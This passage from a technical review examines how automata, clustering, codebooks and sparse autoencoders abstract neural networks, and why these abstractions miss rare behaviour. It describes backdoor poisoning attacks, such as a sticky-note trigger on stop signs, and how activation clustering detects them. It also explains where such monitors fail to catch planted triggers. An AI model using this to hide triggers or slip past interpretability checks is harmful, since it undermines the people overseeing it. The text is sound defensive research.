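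In the other kind, one region of the partition gets paired with two different states of L*'s automaton. That automaton is always the smallest one for the language it accepts, so some continuation must be accepted from one state and rejected from the other. Weiss and colleagues add this continuation to the strings that led to the region and run the results through the network. If L*'s automaton is wrong about any of them, they have a counterexample. Otherwise, the region contains internal states that the network treats differently, so the partition is too coarse. They then fit a classifier to separate the conflicting states, which adds one region. The first split instead cuts the space along several dimensions at once, because otherwise the procedure may settle on a tiny, wrong automaton.

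Every counterexample from this procedure is therefore a string on which the network and the proposed automaton differ, and every split of the partition is based on a specific input. With a grid or k-means, the researcher fixes the partition in advance, without such evidence that it is fine enough.

### What the search found

On the email network, the search found "25.net", which the network wrongly accepted, 1.6 seconds after L* proposed the relevant automaton. It found two other wrongly accepted strings, "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", in 2.3 and 3.6 seconds. When Weiss and colleagues answered the equivalence queries by random sampling instead, they found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one they had supplied at the start.

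Random sampling was unlikely to find an accepted string made of two letters or digits followed by ".net". The network's alphabet has 38 symbols, which gives about 3 billion six-character strings. Even if the network accepted all 1,296 strings of this form, they would make up only one in 2.3 million. The refinement method could find one quickly because it used differences between internal states to choose which strings to try.

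The procedure exposed several of the network's mistakes, but it never produced a usable automaton that contained them. After 178 seconds L* returned an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and it ran out of time during the next revision. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

On balanced parentheses, L* learned one more level of nesting from each counterexample. Within 400 seconds, refinement produced automata that were correct to depth 8 for both networks, while random sampling reached depth 2 for one and 3 for the other. Unlike random sampling, refinement also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted, even though that network had made no errors on more than 44,000 training strings.

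Weiss and colleagues trained another network to accept strings containing one or more 1s, then 2s, and so on up to 5s, with letters scattered among them. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct automaton for this rule. Since the network had classified all 22,000 training and test strings correctly, the automaton agreed with it on every one. A researcher who stopped there would have had a description of what the network was supposed to do, with none of its mistakes. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network wrongly accepted "aca11". By the time limit, the automaton had grown to 118 states and agreed with the network on all the training strings and on over 99.9% of sampled strings at every length.

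Weiss and colleagues warn that complete agreement between L*'s automaton and the partition-based one doesn't prove that either is equivalent to the network. In one of their 54 experiments on small random languages, the two agreed on a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

Extraction could miss a trigger in the same way. The joint walk continues only from the first internal state it finds in each region. Suppose a network fails after a ten-symbol sequence, and the state after the first symbol falls in a region that the walk has already explored. The walk does not continue from that state, so it may never try the other nine symbols. If none of L*'s queries contains the sequence, L* will not add a state for it either. The two automata can then agree even though both lack the failure.

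Okudono and colleagues extended the approach to networks that output a number, such as a probability, instead of a yes or no. Their search fits a mapping from the network's internal states to the automaton's and uses it to rank candidate strings by how likely they are to be counterexamples. A string counts as a counterexample only if the network's output differs from the automaton's by at least a set tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.05, a string is not a counterexample when the network assigns a dangerous outcome a probability of 4% and the automaton assigns it zero.

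### Building the automaton around a requirement

Checking whether a network ever breaks a particular rule, which is often the goal, may not require a faithful automaton. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the rule as a specification, an automaton that accepts every string the network is allowed to accept. A violation is a string that the network accepts and the specification rejects. They generated 30 random automata, trained a network on each, and compared three ways of finding violations of 138 specifications, with a limit of ten minutes per run.

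| Method | Specifications with a violation found | Average time | Average length of violation | Average queries to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 symbols | 286,063 |
| Checking a finished automaton | 30 | 444 s | 7 symbols | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed search | 109 | 21 s | 11 symbols | 28,318 |

The networks violated at least 122 of the 138 specifications, but the exact number is unknown. Checking a finished automaton therefore exposed at most 25% of the violated specifications, and property-directed search exposed at most 89%. The comparison partly reflects speed. Khmelnitsky and colleagues built the finished automata with a version of L* that uses random sampling for its equivalence queries, and the average time of 444 seconds suggests that many runs reached the time limit. Weiss and colleagues' refinement might have done better.

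Random testing did well on these networks but found no mistakes in the email network, probably because these networks made mistakes more often. Khmelnitsky and colleagues required only 95% accuracy on the training strings, and random testing will soon find a mistake in a network that is wrong on a few percent of inputs.

Property-directed search combines the other two methods. L* builds an automaton, and a standard algorithm checks whether it accepts any string that the specification forbids. If it does, the researcher runs that string through the network. If the network also accepts it, the violation is real and the search stops. If the network rejects it, the string is a spurious counterexample, meaning that only the automaton makes the mistake, and L* uses the string to improve the automaton. If the automaton satisfies the specification, random testing looks for strings that the network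 accepts and the automaton rejects. Any such string goes back to L*. If testing finds none, the search ends with a statistical guarantee that allows for some error.

The search can use an automaton long before the automaton is accurate. Even a crude one can be used to find strings that might break the rule, and checking each string takes a single run of the network. L* uses the spurious counterexamples to correct the automaton on strings relevant to the rule, so it does less work on distinctions that don't affect the rule. The final automata averaged 26 states, against 319 for the method that extracts first and checks afterward.

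Khmelnitsky and colleagues also tested networks trained to recognize chains of contact between people, like those used to trace infections. The specification ruled out any chain in which one person had never met the next. In all seven networks, property-directed search found a violation using an automaton with only two states, in 0.41 seconds on average. Extracting an automaton before checking it took 656 seconds and produced 124 states on average. A two-state automaton can hardly describe such a network faithfully, but the search could still use it to find a mistake.

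An automaton can also help find a family of mistakes from a single one. One network wrongly accepted the string "abcee", and "abce" formed a loop in the extracted automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times, and the network wrongly accepted every version. They found a loop that kept producing violations in 81 of their 109 cases. A developer can learn more from such a loop than from one long random string.

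A rare trigger is harder to find. If L*'s automaton contains no trigger state, it may satisfy the specification. The search then depends on its random test to find a string that sets off the trigger, so it is no more likely to succeed than random testing alone.

### Game-playing networks

The networks discussed so far classify strings, but a network that acts in an environment also affects which states it visits next. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) extracted automata from recurrent networks that play Atari games. They used autoencoders, small networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Each unit in the compressed version can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the compressed version has finitely many possible settings.

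Koul and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the game network's recorded memory states and another on features of the screen, then inserted both into the network. If the reconstructions were too poor, they trained the combined network further to match the original network's action probabilities. They then ran the combined network, recorded every transition between discrete states, and merged states to get the smallest machine consistent with the record. Each state in this machine has an associated action.

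In four of the six games, the discretized network scored the same as the original or nearly the same. The smallest machine for Pong had three states. But in Breakout, the original scored 773 and the discretized versions scored between 377 and 423. In Space Invaders, the score fell from 1,820 to between 1,040 and 1,430.

Koul and colleagues traced the losses to poor reconstruction in rare parts of the game. After clearing the first board in Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The discretized network never presses it, and the game times out. An autoencoder learns to keep its average error low, and a state that comes up once per board barely affects the average. Koul and colleagues had widened the training data with games in which the network sometimes took random actions, but this didn't prevent the loss. The button press was already gone before merging shrank one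 of the Breakout machines from 1,898 states to 8, which left its score of 423 unchanged.

Three years later, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), a group that included two of the original researchers, re-examined such machines in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They report that the smallest machines had merged game situations that look quite different to a person, which hid the points where the network made a choice. They went back to the large machines to find decision points, states from which the next step depends on the screen. They then deleted branches at these points one at a time, starting with the least used, and kept each deletion if the score held up.

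In all seven Atari games studied, every decision point could be removed without lowering the score, leaving a fixed sequence of actions that ignores the screen. One Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. In Pong, the network had been branching on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, but the choice did not affect the result.

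Koul and colleagues described their Pong machine as a set of rules that picks each action based on the current screen, without using memory. The machine that Danesh and colleagues extracted ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of actions. Both get the maximum score of 21 because the games are deterministic. If the ball started somewhere new, the first machine might react to it, while the second would continue its sequence. We can't tell from a perfect score in the familiar game which machine the network would resemble.

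Deleting the least used branches first also risks losing rare behavior. A branch that handles an emergency would be among the first deleted, and the score would drop only if the emergency came up during testing. Danesh and colleagues made the deletions to test whether the network's choices mattered strategically, and they say the pruned machine need not be logically equivalent to the original.

The results were less clear-cut when the tasks involved chance. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with random variation, pruning left 184 of 195 decision points in one machine and 230 of 249 in another. When randomness was added to the Atari games, different episodes passed through largely separate sets of states. The small machines may therefore be small largely because the network played the same game over and over.

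### Merging during training

If training merges the states that don't need to be separate, extraction is less likely to go wrong. Merrill and Tsilivis found signs that training does this, using a different extraction method. They begin with a tree that has a separate state for every prefix of every sample string. They merge two states if both accept or both reject and the network's state vectors for them point in nearly the same direction.

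The result depends on how strict "nearly" is. For strings that repeat "ab", a loose threshold merged too many states and gave an automaton that accepted only the empty string. A strict threshold gave a correct automaton with many redundant states, which a standard algorithm could then remove safely. The merging rule checks only the output condition from the previous section and relies on the vectors' similarity to satisfy the transition condition.

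Merrill and Tsilivis then compared the same networks at different stages of training. The networks reached 100% accuracy on held-out strings within one or two passes through the data, but their internal states kept getting simpler. The method needed far fewer sample strings to find the correct automaton after 20 passes than after 2, and the automata generally had fewer states before the final clean-up. Networks with the same test accuracy can therefore differ in how easy they are to discretize.

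van Rossem and Saxe offer an explanation for this merging, based on their parity networks. Suppose two input sequences have nearby internal states and call for the same outputs from then on. If the network already gets one of them right, moving the other state closer to it also improves the other's output, because nearby states produce similar outputs. Training therefore pulls the two together. In their mathematical model, this happens only if the training data never call for different outputs after the same continuation. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged in their experiment met this condition.

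Merging also requires enough data and small enough initial weights. Otherwise the network fits the training strings with a tree of separate states and does no better than chance on longer strings.

This account suggests that if a recurrent network's training data contain a planted trigger along with the bad output, the network's states before and after the trigger should stay apart, because they call for different outputs. The distinction then remains in the network even if the extraction procedure misses it. If the training data never include a distinction that matters for safety, the network itself may merge the two cases, and an exact automaton would reproduce that mistake.

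Developers can also train a network to behave more like an automaton. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* adds a training penalty on weights that stretch the distances between states, which made extraction more robust. The study also uses simple recurrent networks, citing earlier findings that accurate automata are harder to extract from LSTMs and similar designs.

Transformers fit this account less well. They have no single state that they update symbol by symbol, so merged states don't automatically form the loops of an automaton. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on modular subtraction and found no clear merging in its hidden states. Its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, did merge after first increasing in number.

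## Does a discretized transformer match the original on rare and unfamiliar inputs?

A discretized transformer can match the original almost perfectly on familiar inputs, but agreement often drops on unfamiliar ones. Rare inputs pose a separate problem, because the usual methods choose regions of the state space that keep the average error low, and large errors on a few unusual states barely raise that average.

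### Why clustering neglects rare states

Researchers have long used k-means on recurrent networks. It places its centers to minimize the total squared distance from each state to its nearest center. Suppose a researcher records a million internal states, and ten of them come from inputs that lead to a failure. If each of the ten lies 10 units from its nearest center, they add 10 × 10² = 1,000 to the total squared distance, so giving them their own center would reduce the total by at most 1,000.

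The same center could reduce the error far more elsewhere. Suppose an ordinary cluster has 100,000 states, spread along one dimension in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a variance of 1. With a single center at the mean, its total squared error is 100,000. With two centers, one on each side of the mean, the average squared error per state falls from 1 to 1 − 2/π, or about 0.363, which reduces the total by about 63,700. The new center therefore goes to the ordinary cluster, and the ten failure states keep sharing a center with harmless ones.

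To get the center, the rare group would need 637 states at the same distance, or its ten states would have to be about 80 units away. Adding centers helps slowly. If the ordinary cluster has a variance of 1 in at least six independent directions, we can keep halving it along new directions, and each split reduces the squared error by more than 1,000 until the cluster has 64 centers. If the million states form ten such clusters, those clusters will use 640 centers before the rare states get one.

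K-means doesn't always find the best placement, and a lucky starting position can put a center on the rare states. But its objective doesn't depend on what the network does next. A difference of 10 units that turns a safe output into an unsafe one counts as much as a difference of 10 units that leaves the output unchanged.

Learned codebooks can also be biased toward common states. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* moves each codebook vector toward the average of the states assigned to it, so a few unusual states grouped with many common ones barely move the vector. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to train the codebook jointly with a detector of reasoning errors. This favors codebooks that keep the distinctions needed for detection, but it can help only with the kinds of error in the training examples.

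### Simplified attention on bracket sequences

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of how simplified transformers behave on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers on Dyck-(20,10), a language of balanced brackets with 20 bracket types, nested up to 10 deep. After "([]", for example, the correct closing bracket is ")".

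The transformers had two layers, with one attention head in each. An attention head gives every token a query vector and a key vector, and a token draws most heavily on the earlier tokens whose keys best match its query. The first layer roughly computed the nesting depth at each position, and the second used that depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer by recording its keys and queries on 1,000 training sequences and fitting two kinds of approximation. One used k-means to replace each key and query with the nearest cluster center. The other projected the 32-dimensional keys and queries onto the few directions in which they varied most. Projection isn't discretization, because the values stay continuous, but it also discards whatever varied little in the recordings.

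They then compared each coarse version with the original network on several test sets of 20,000 sequences. One set contained new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. Other sets had new patterns or deeper nesting, up to 20 levels. The original network was perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on the more deeply nested sequences.

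With only four dimensions, the projected version made the same predictions as the original on nearly 100% of the familiar test cases. It deviated considerably on new patterns, although the original still answered almost all of them correctly. It also agreed less with the original on deeper sequences. The clustered version likewise agreed well with the original on familiar patterns and less well on new patterns and depths, so a researcher who tested only familiar cases would have had no reason to doubt either version.

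When the coarse versions made mistakes, they often attended to a bracket an even number of positions from the correct one. In a balanced sequence, two matching brackets always have an even number of symbols between them, so whether a depth is odd or even is a prominent feature of the keys and queries. The coarse versions kept this feature but blurred the exact depth. When Friedman and colleagues sorted the keys and queries into 16 clusters each, most clusters corresponded to a particular depth, but some mixed depths two levels apart. The familiar sequences had at most 30 symbols, and in such simple cases it may be enough to know whether the depth is odd or even.

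Plots of the keys and queries suggested that the network used additional directions to represent depths beyond ten. A projection fitted to shallower sequences would drop those directions. An eight-dimensional version made much the same mistakes as the original at shallow depths, but their mistakes diverged beyond depth ten.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, found a similar mismatch in language models. They studied dictionaries, learned lists of directions for describing internal states. When the inputs changed, for example from one language to another, the directions the model mainly used rotated away from those in the dictionary. They proved that, under a mild condition, the extra reconstruction error grows in proportion to the square of this misalignment, within fixed upper and lower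 limits.

Developers can repair much of the damage that discretization causes on unfamiliar inputs by rotating and refitting the dictionary, without labels or retraining the language model. But they must first record the model's internal states on those inputs, which they can do for a new language but not for an unknown trigger.

### A simplification that does better than the network

Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that uses no recorded data. The original second layer spreads its attention over many brackets, with most of it usually on one. They replaced this with one-hot attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring bracket. The change had little effect on familiar and new patterns, but on deeper sequences the simplified network was slightly more accurate than the original.

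On some deeply nested sequences, the original network gives the correct bracket the highest score but leaves too much attention on other brackets, so its answer is wrong. One-hot attention removes the attention on the other brackets, so the simplified network answers correctly on inputs where the original, which is the network in use, fails.

Overestimating the network is the more obviously dangerous error, since a reviewer who tests the coarse model sees no failure. But underestimating the network can be dangerous too. For example, a language model might still be able to write working attack code in an unfamiliar programming language when its coarse model can't. Reviewers who rely on the coarse model will then conclude that the network can write attack code only in familiar languages. In both cases the coarse model fails to show unsafe behavior that the network has, so its unsafe-input recall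 falls.

Underestimating how far a behavior generalizes is less harmful when the behavior is safe. If the original network refuses harmful requests in an unfamiliar language but the coarse model complies, reviewers get a false alarm, which they can discover by running the original on the same request. If the coarse model misses an unsafe behavior instead, they have no such request to check.

### Code completion

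The bracket networks were tiny, so Friedman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a more practical task, predicting the next character in computer code. They trained four-layer transformers on about 200,000 Java functions and then projected the keys and queries of one attention head at a time. When the original model predicted a character correctly, the simplified versions agreed with it less often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java.

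The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the function, such as a variable name. One attention head was mainly responsible, apparently an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps copy what followed. Simplifying this head alone reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. The gaps were smaller for spaces and standard keywords, perhaps because nearby characters are usually enough to predict them.

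Agreement was also lower overall on characters the original predicted wrongly. This may be the experiment's most worrying result for safety, because a coarse model can reproduce a network's successes and still predict its mistakes poorly.

Simplified models did worse than the originals on only some kinds of unfamiliar input. There was no discernible gap on Java functions nested more deeply than any in training, possibly because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. In another test, transformers translated simple instructions into sequences of commands. The simplified versions did about as well as the originals on new combinations that included a verb seen only in isolation during training, but showed a small, consistent gap on longer sequences. It would have been hard to predict which kinds of unfamiliar input would produce a gap.

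Friedman and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gaps. The sample used to fit the clusters or projections may lack the relevant states, in which case adding unfamiliar examples should help. Or the sample may include those states, but the feature that matters may account for so little of the variation that the method discards it. The clustering arithmetic above shows how easily that can happen. They simplified only one component at a time in their experiments, and they expect that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

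### Training the network around its codebooks

In the codebook features method, Tamkin and colleagues replaced a network's activations with sums of the k closest codes, then fine-tuned the whole network so it could adapt to the discretization. Performance was significantly worse when they trained only the codebooks and kept the network's own weights fixed.

Tamkin and colleagues' most revealing test used sequences from a finite-state machine with 100 states. From each state, the machine moves to one of ten others with equal probability. The transformer sees the states as two-digit numbers, one digit at a time, and learns to predict the next digit. Even a perfect model would often guess wrong because the next state is random, so they also had the networks generate sequences and measured how many of the transitions were valid, meaning the machine could have made them.

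| Codebooks | Next-token accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention only, k = 1 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 1 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 4 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 16 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Attention and MLP, k = 128 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

An MLP, or feed-forward block, is the part of each layer that processes every token separately. With one code at every attention and MLP site, next-token accuracy fell by about one percentage point, while the share of valid transitions fell by 33 points. Accuracy counts only the top guess for each digit, so it stays the same if a network keeps its top guesses but gives more probability to digits that lead to an impossible state. This probably explains much of the difference.

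The same problem occurs to a lesser degree at larger values of k. At k = 16, accuracy was only 0.04 points below the original's, but 8.5% of transitions were invalid, compared with 3.2% for the original. At k = 128, the codebook network was slightly more accurate than the original but still made more invalid transitions. The improvement may not be due to k alone, since the number of codes in each codebook also varied, from 2,000 to 20,000. If an invalid transition represented an unsafe action, next-token accuracy would have been a very poor way to choose among these networks.

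The codebooks did well in other respects. Tamkin and colleagues found individual codes that identified states of the machine with an average precision of 97.1%, against 70.5% for the best single neurons. Swapping in the codes for a different state made the network predict as if the machine were in that state. These results are good evidence that a codebook can capture a machine with many states. But all 100 states were in regular use, each coming up about once in 100 steps on average, and the experiment didn't include a state that occurs only once in a million steps.

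Evidence from natural text also concerns common distinctions. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), a codebook trained on film reviews assigned the word "entertainment" one code in a negative review and another in a positive one. Negative reviews accounted for 91% of the first code's uses, and positive reviews accounted for 97% of the second's.

Fine-tuning adds a further difficulty because it produces a different network. Tamkin and colleagues trained this network to predict the next token in the data and to keep the chosen codes close to its own activations. Neither objective involves comparing its outputs with the original's. On short children's stories, a codebook network reached 57.9% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for the pretrained model they started from, because the extra training more than made up for the bottleneck.

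Any difference from the original matters less if developers deploy the codebook network itself. If they use it to study the original, it is weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests. A rare failure of the original may disappear in fine-tuning, since the network can fit ordinary training data without it, and the new network may have failures that the original lacks.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

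Researchers now often study internal states with a sparse autoencoder, which represents each state as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a long learned list. The weights are continuous, so a feature can be weak or strong, whereas a code in a codebook is either on or off. With the same list and the same number of active entries, an autoencoder could in principle reconstruct any state at least as well as a codebook, because it could set all the active weights to 1. A codebook is therefore likely to have trouble keeping information that autoencoders lose.

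The information lost in discretizing includes rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial states from 3,200 known features. The most common feature appeared in about one state in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. They trained four types of autoencoder, and each one's reconstructions reproduced 71% of the variance among the states. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

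Even when Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder still recovered almost none of them, while the best recovered 99.9%. They also tried autoencoders on real language models, keeping some of the autoencoders' components at or near random values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on the standard tests, for example 0.87 against 0.90 for the interpretability of their features. Good scores therefore don't show that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

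A single direction can also inflate explained variance. Many language models produce massive activations, which are very large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction, the first principal component. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

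In that model, all directions other than the dominant one together hold only about 0.11% of the variance. Losing a third of this adds less than 0.04% to the total error, so the overall score hardly changes. But those directions contain most of the differences between texts. K-means minimizes the same kind of squared error, so clustering the raw states of such a model would probably use many of its centers to represent the dominant direction.

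Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back afterward. This reduced the error in the other directions by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Before the correction, the autoencoders left 12% to 33% of the variance in those other directions unexplained, and for most models the correction recovers only a small part of it.

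Larger sparse autoencoders still fail to reconstruct part of a model's internal states. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the original state could predict about half of this error. In the middle layers studied, the rest of the error stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew, provided the number of active features stayed about the same. Larger autoencoders mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

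Because these errors are systematic, a bigger dictionary may still describe the same inputs badly. But Engels and colleagues could predict the size of the error from the state itself, explaining between 70% and 95% of its variation in most layers. A developer could use such a prediction to flag inputs on which the simplified model is unreliable, then examine the original network on those inputs. The prediction might not work, though, on kinds of text absent from the data used to fit it.

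The effect on the model's output can be severe. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced the internal states at one layer of Llama-3-8B with an autoencoder's reconstruction and let the remaining layers run as usual. At layer 30, near the end of the network, the modified model's top prediction matched the original's 67% of the time. The figure was 36% at layer 20 and 0.8% at layer 4. They applied the same sparsity rule to every autoencoder, though some may have been trained with a different one, and this may partly explain the low figures.

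Reconstruction errors in early layers passed through more layers, which amplified them strongly, in some cases within one or two steps. Errors in later layers started smaller and barely grew. This fits the error recursion from the section on merging states, with a stretching factor that varies with depth. In GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model, the choice of layer made little difference.

Even the best of these results, 67% agreement, is far too low to show that the reconstruction preserves rare behavior. Under the bound in the opening section, it could entirely miss an unsafe behavior that occurs on less than a third of inputs. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal derive a mathematical certificate from their measurements, but it limits only the original model's average prediction loss on text from the same source. A model can meet that limit and still behave very differently from its reconstruction on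 a few inputs.

### Finite states in large language models

All these methods impose a simpler structure on the network. If the internal states of large language models already fell into a modest number of well-separated groups, a coarse model could follow those groups and lose little. Recent work gives only limited evidence that they do.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) sorted a sample of 25,000 sentences from the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, into 12 k-means clusters, based on each sentence's average internal state at layer 15. A different method, which forms clusters only where states are densely packed, labeled 77.1% of the sentences as noise. The study used k-means partly because it assigns every sentence to a cluster. This makes the result easier to use, but the cluster boundaries may run through regions with no natural gap.

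The clusters were also only weakly related to the apparent purpose of each sentence. Their agreement with separately assigned labels was 0.131, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The clusters may still capture something real about the model, but a reader can't assume they correspond to recognizable steps in its reasoning.

Predicting a process with very few states can require a continuous representation. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models sequences from hidden Markov models with four hidden states each. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states at random and emits a symbol at each step. The best possible predictor must track the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. These probabilities can take infinitely many values, so in general no division of them into finitely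 many groups reproduces the best predictions exactly.

The language models came close to the best predictions as the sequences grew longer, but none of the algorithms that Dai and colleagues compared matched the models' behavior in all 75 settings. The researchers also found low-dimensional representations inside the models that drove the predictions and changed with the properties of the sequence. A coarse model built from one kind of sequence may therefore leave out a representation that the network relies on for another kind of sequence.

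Park and Choi propose that language models reuse something like an automaton's states, but that these states can overlap and be active to different degrees. A token's internal state could then belong partly to several groups, which a partition into separate regions can't express. In their account, a model that has learned a broad rule also applies it to an unfamiliar special case because the special case activates the same state, so the network itself has merged the two cases. Their evidence so far comes from the models' answers rather than their internal states.

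The model's design also affects how well an automaton describes a language model over long sequences. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) trained models with 275 million parameters to follow finite-state processes and tested them on sequences up to 250 times longer than those in training. The designs differed clearly in how far beyond the training length they stayed accurate. Hybrids of attention and recurrent layers were nearly perfect on the three simpler classes of process. For a design that generalizes less well, an automaton built from short sequences could mislead in the same way as for the recurrent networks of Tiňo and colleagues.

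*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small automata from the recorded actions of language-model agents rather than their internal states, and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. The automata record only which action came directly after which, so building them takes milliseconds. A new sequence of actions has a path through them if and only if the records contain every pair of consecutive actions in it.

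Another option is to make the transformer discrete from the start. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable programs from a transformer designed for that purpose. If developers deploy that transformer, discretization can't have lost any rare behavior, because there is no continuous original. They still have to test whether the extracted program matches the transformer. The large language models already in use have continuous internal states, so developers would have to train replacements for them to use this approach.

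## Can clustered internal states reveal planted triggers and harmful requests?

Clustering a network's internal states can reveal a planted trigger if the researcher has inputs that contain it. It can also flag many harmful requests that resemble known ones. It is much less reliable on disguised requests and on triggers nobody has found yet.

The case for discretization as a safety tool is that internal states contain distinctions that outputs don't show. A classifier may give two inputs the same label for different reasons, and its internal states for the two may then differ. Clustering can reveal that difference even when nobody knew to look for it.

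### Finding poisoned training examples

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, used this idea to find poisoned training data. In the attack they studied, someone adds a trigger to some training examples and mislabels them. For instance, the researchers put a picture of a sticky note on stop signs and labeled them as speed limit signs. A network trained on these images labels both real speed limit signs and stop signs with a note as "speed limit". But it relies on different features in the two cases, so the activations in its last hidden layer differ.

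Activation clustering records the last hidden layer's activations for every training example and groups them by label. It reduces each example's activations to ten numbers, then uses k-means to split the examples under each label into two clusters.

K-means always returns two clusters, so the researcher still has to work out whether one of them is poisoned. Size was a useful clue, because clean classes usually split fairly evenly and poisoned ones usually didn't. But it wasn't conclusive, since one traffic sign class with 30% poisoned examples split 29 to 71, and the most uneven clean classes split 30 to 70. The best check was to remove a cluster, train a new network on the remaining data and see how it classified the removed examples. If it gave most of them a different label, the cluster was probably poisoned.

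| Dataset | Trigger | Share poisoned | Accuracy at separating poisoned from clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Inverted pixels in one corner | 10% | 99.97% |
| Traffic signs (LISA) | Sticky note on a stop sign | 15% and 33% | 100% |
| Movie reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Odd signature at the end | 10% | 100% |

When Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels of the digit images instead, accuracy was only 58.6%. The network's processing had separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones well enough for two clusters to distinguish them.

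These results depend on favorable conditions. The defender needs the poisoned training examples, which someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have. The poisoned examples must be a minority of their class but not a tiny one, since k-means gives rare states little weight. Their states must also be separable from the clean ones, and *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022) gives counterexamples to that assumption. Activation clustering also failed on triggers that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found such triggers in ordinary networks, and the clustering scores for image sets with and without them overlapped heavily.

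### Scoring a path through the clusters

The order in which a network passes through the clusters as it reads a sequence is also informative, and researchers can describe it with a Markov chain. They cluster the recorded states, count how often the network moves from each cluster to each of the others, and turn the counts into probabilities. If 1 of 1,000 recorded moves from cluster A goes to cluster D, a majority vote would drop that move, but the Markov chain keeps it with a probability of 0.001, so a new sequence that makes the same move stands out as unusual.

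Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, built a more elaborate version for recurrent networks. They wrote each training example as the sequence of clusters the network passed through, arranged the sequences in a tree, and merged branches that ended in the same cluster and had similar probabilities for what came next. One cluster can therefore become several states in the resulting automaton if what happens next depends on how the network reached it.

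The automata had an average fidelity of 94.29% across artificial languages and two sets of movie reviews. On IMDB reviews, automata with transition probabilities had 96% fidelity, compared with 62% for automata that had the same numbers of clusters but kept only the most frequent transitions. Weiss and colleagues' refinement method did about 3 percentage points better on the artificial languages but ran out of time on the reviews, which use many thousands of different words.

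However, the input to Dong and colleagues' automaton is the series of clusters that the network passed through while processing the text, not the text itself, so someone has to run the network first. The network's last state fully determines its answer, so an automaton that receives the cluster containing this state already has much of the information it needs to match that answer. It can monitor a running network, but unlike the automata that Weiss and colleagues extracted, it can't predict how the network will respond to a string it hasn't processed. Even if we accept the fidelity of 94.29%, the automaton could miss every case of an unsafe behavior that occurs on fewer than 5.7% of inputs.

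Dong and colleagues tested their automata as monitors on 1,000 ordinary reviews and 1,000 adversarial ones, which an attack program had altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. For each review, they divided the probability the automaton gave the network's chosen label by the probability it gave the other labels, and treated a low ratio as suspicious.

Dong and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best automata reached about 0.85 on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and 0.93 on IMDB reviews, while those with only two clusters scored between 0.57 and 0.77. They found no clear relationship between an automaton's fidelity and how well it detected bad inputs, so a developer can't use fidelity to choose the best monitor.

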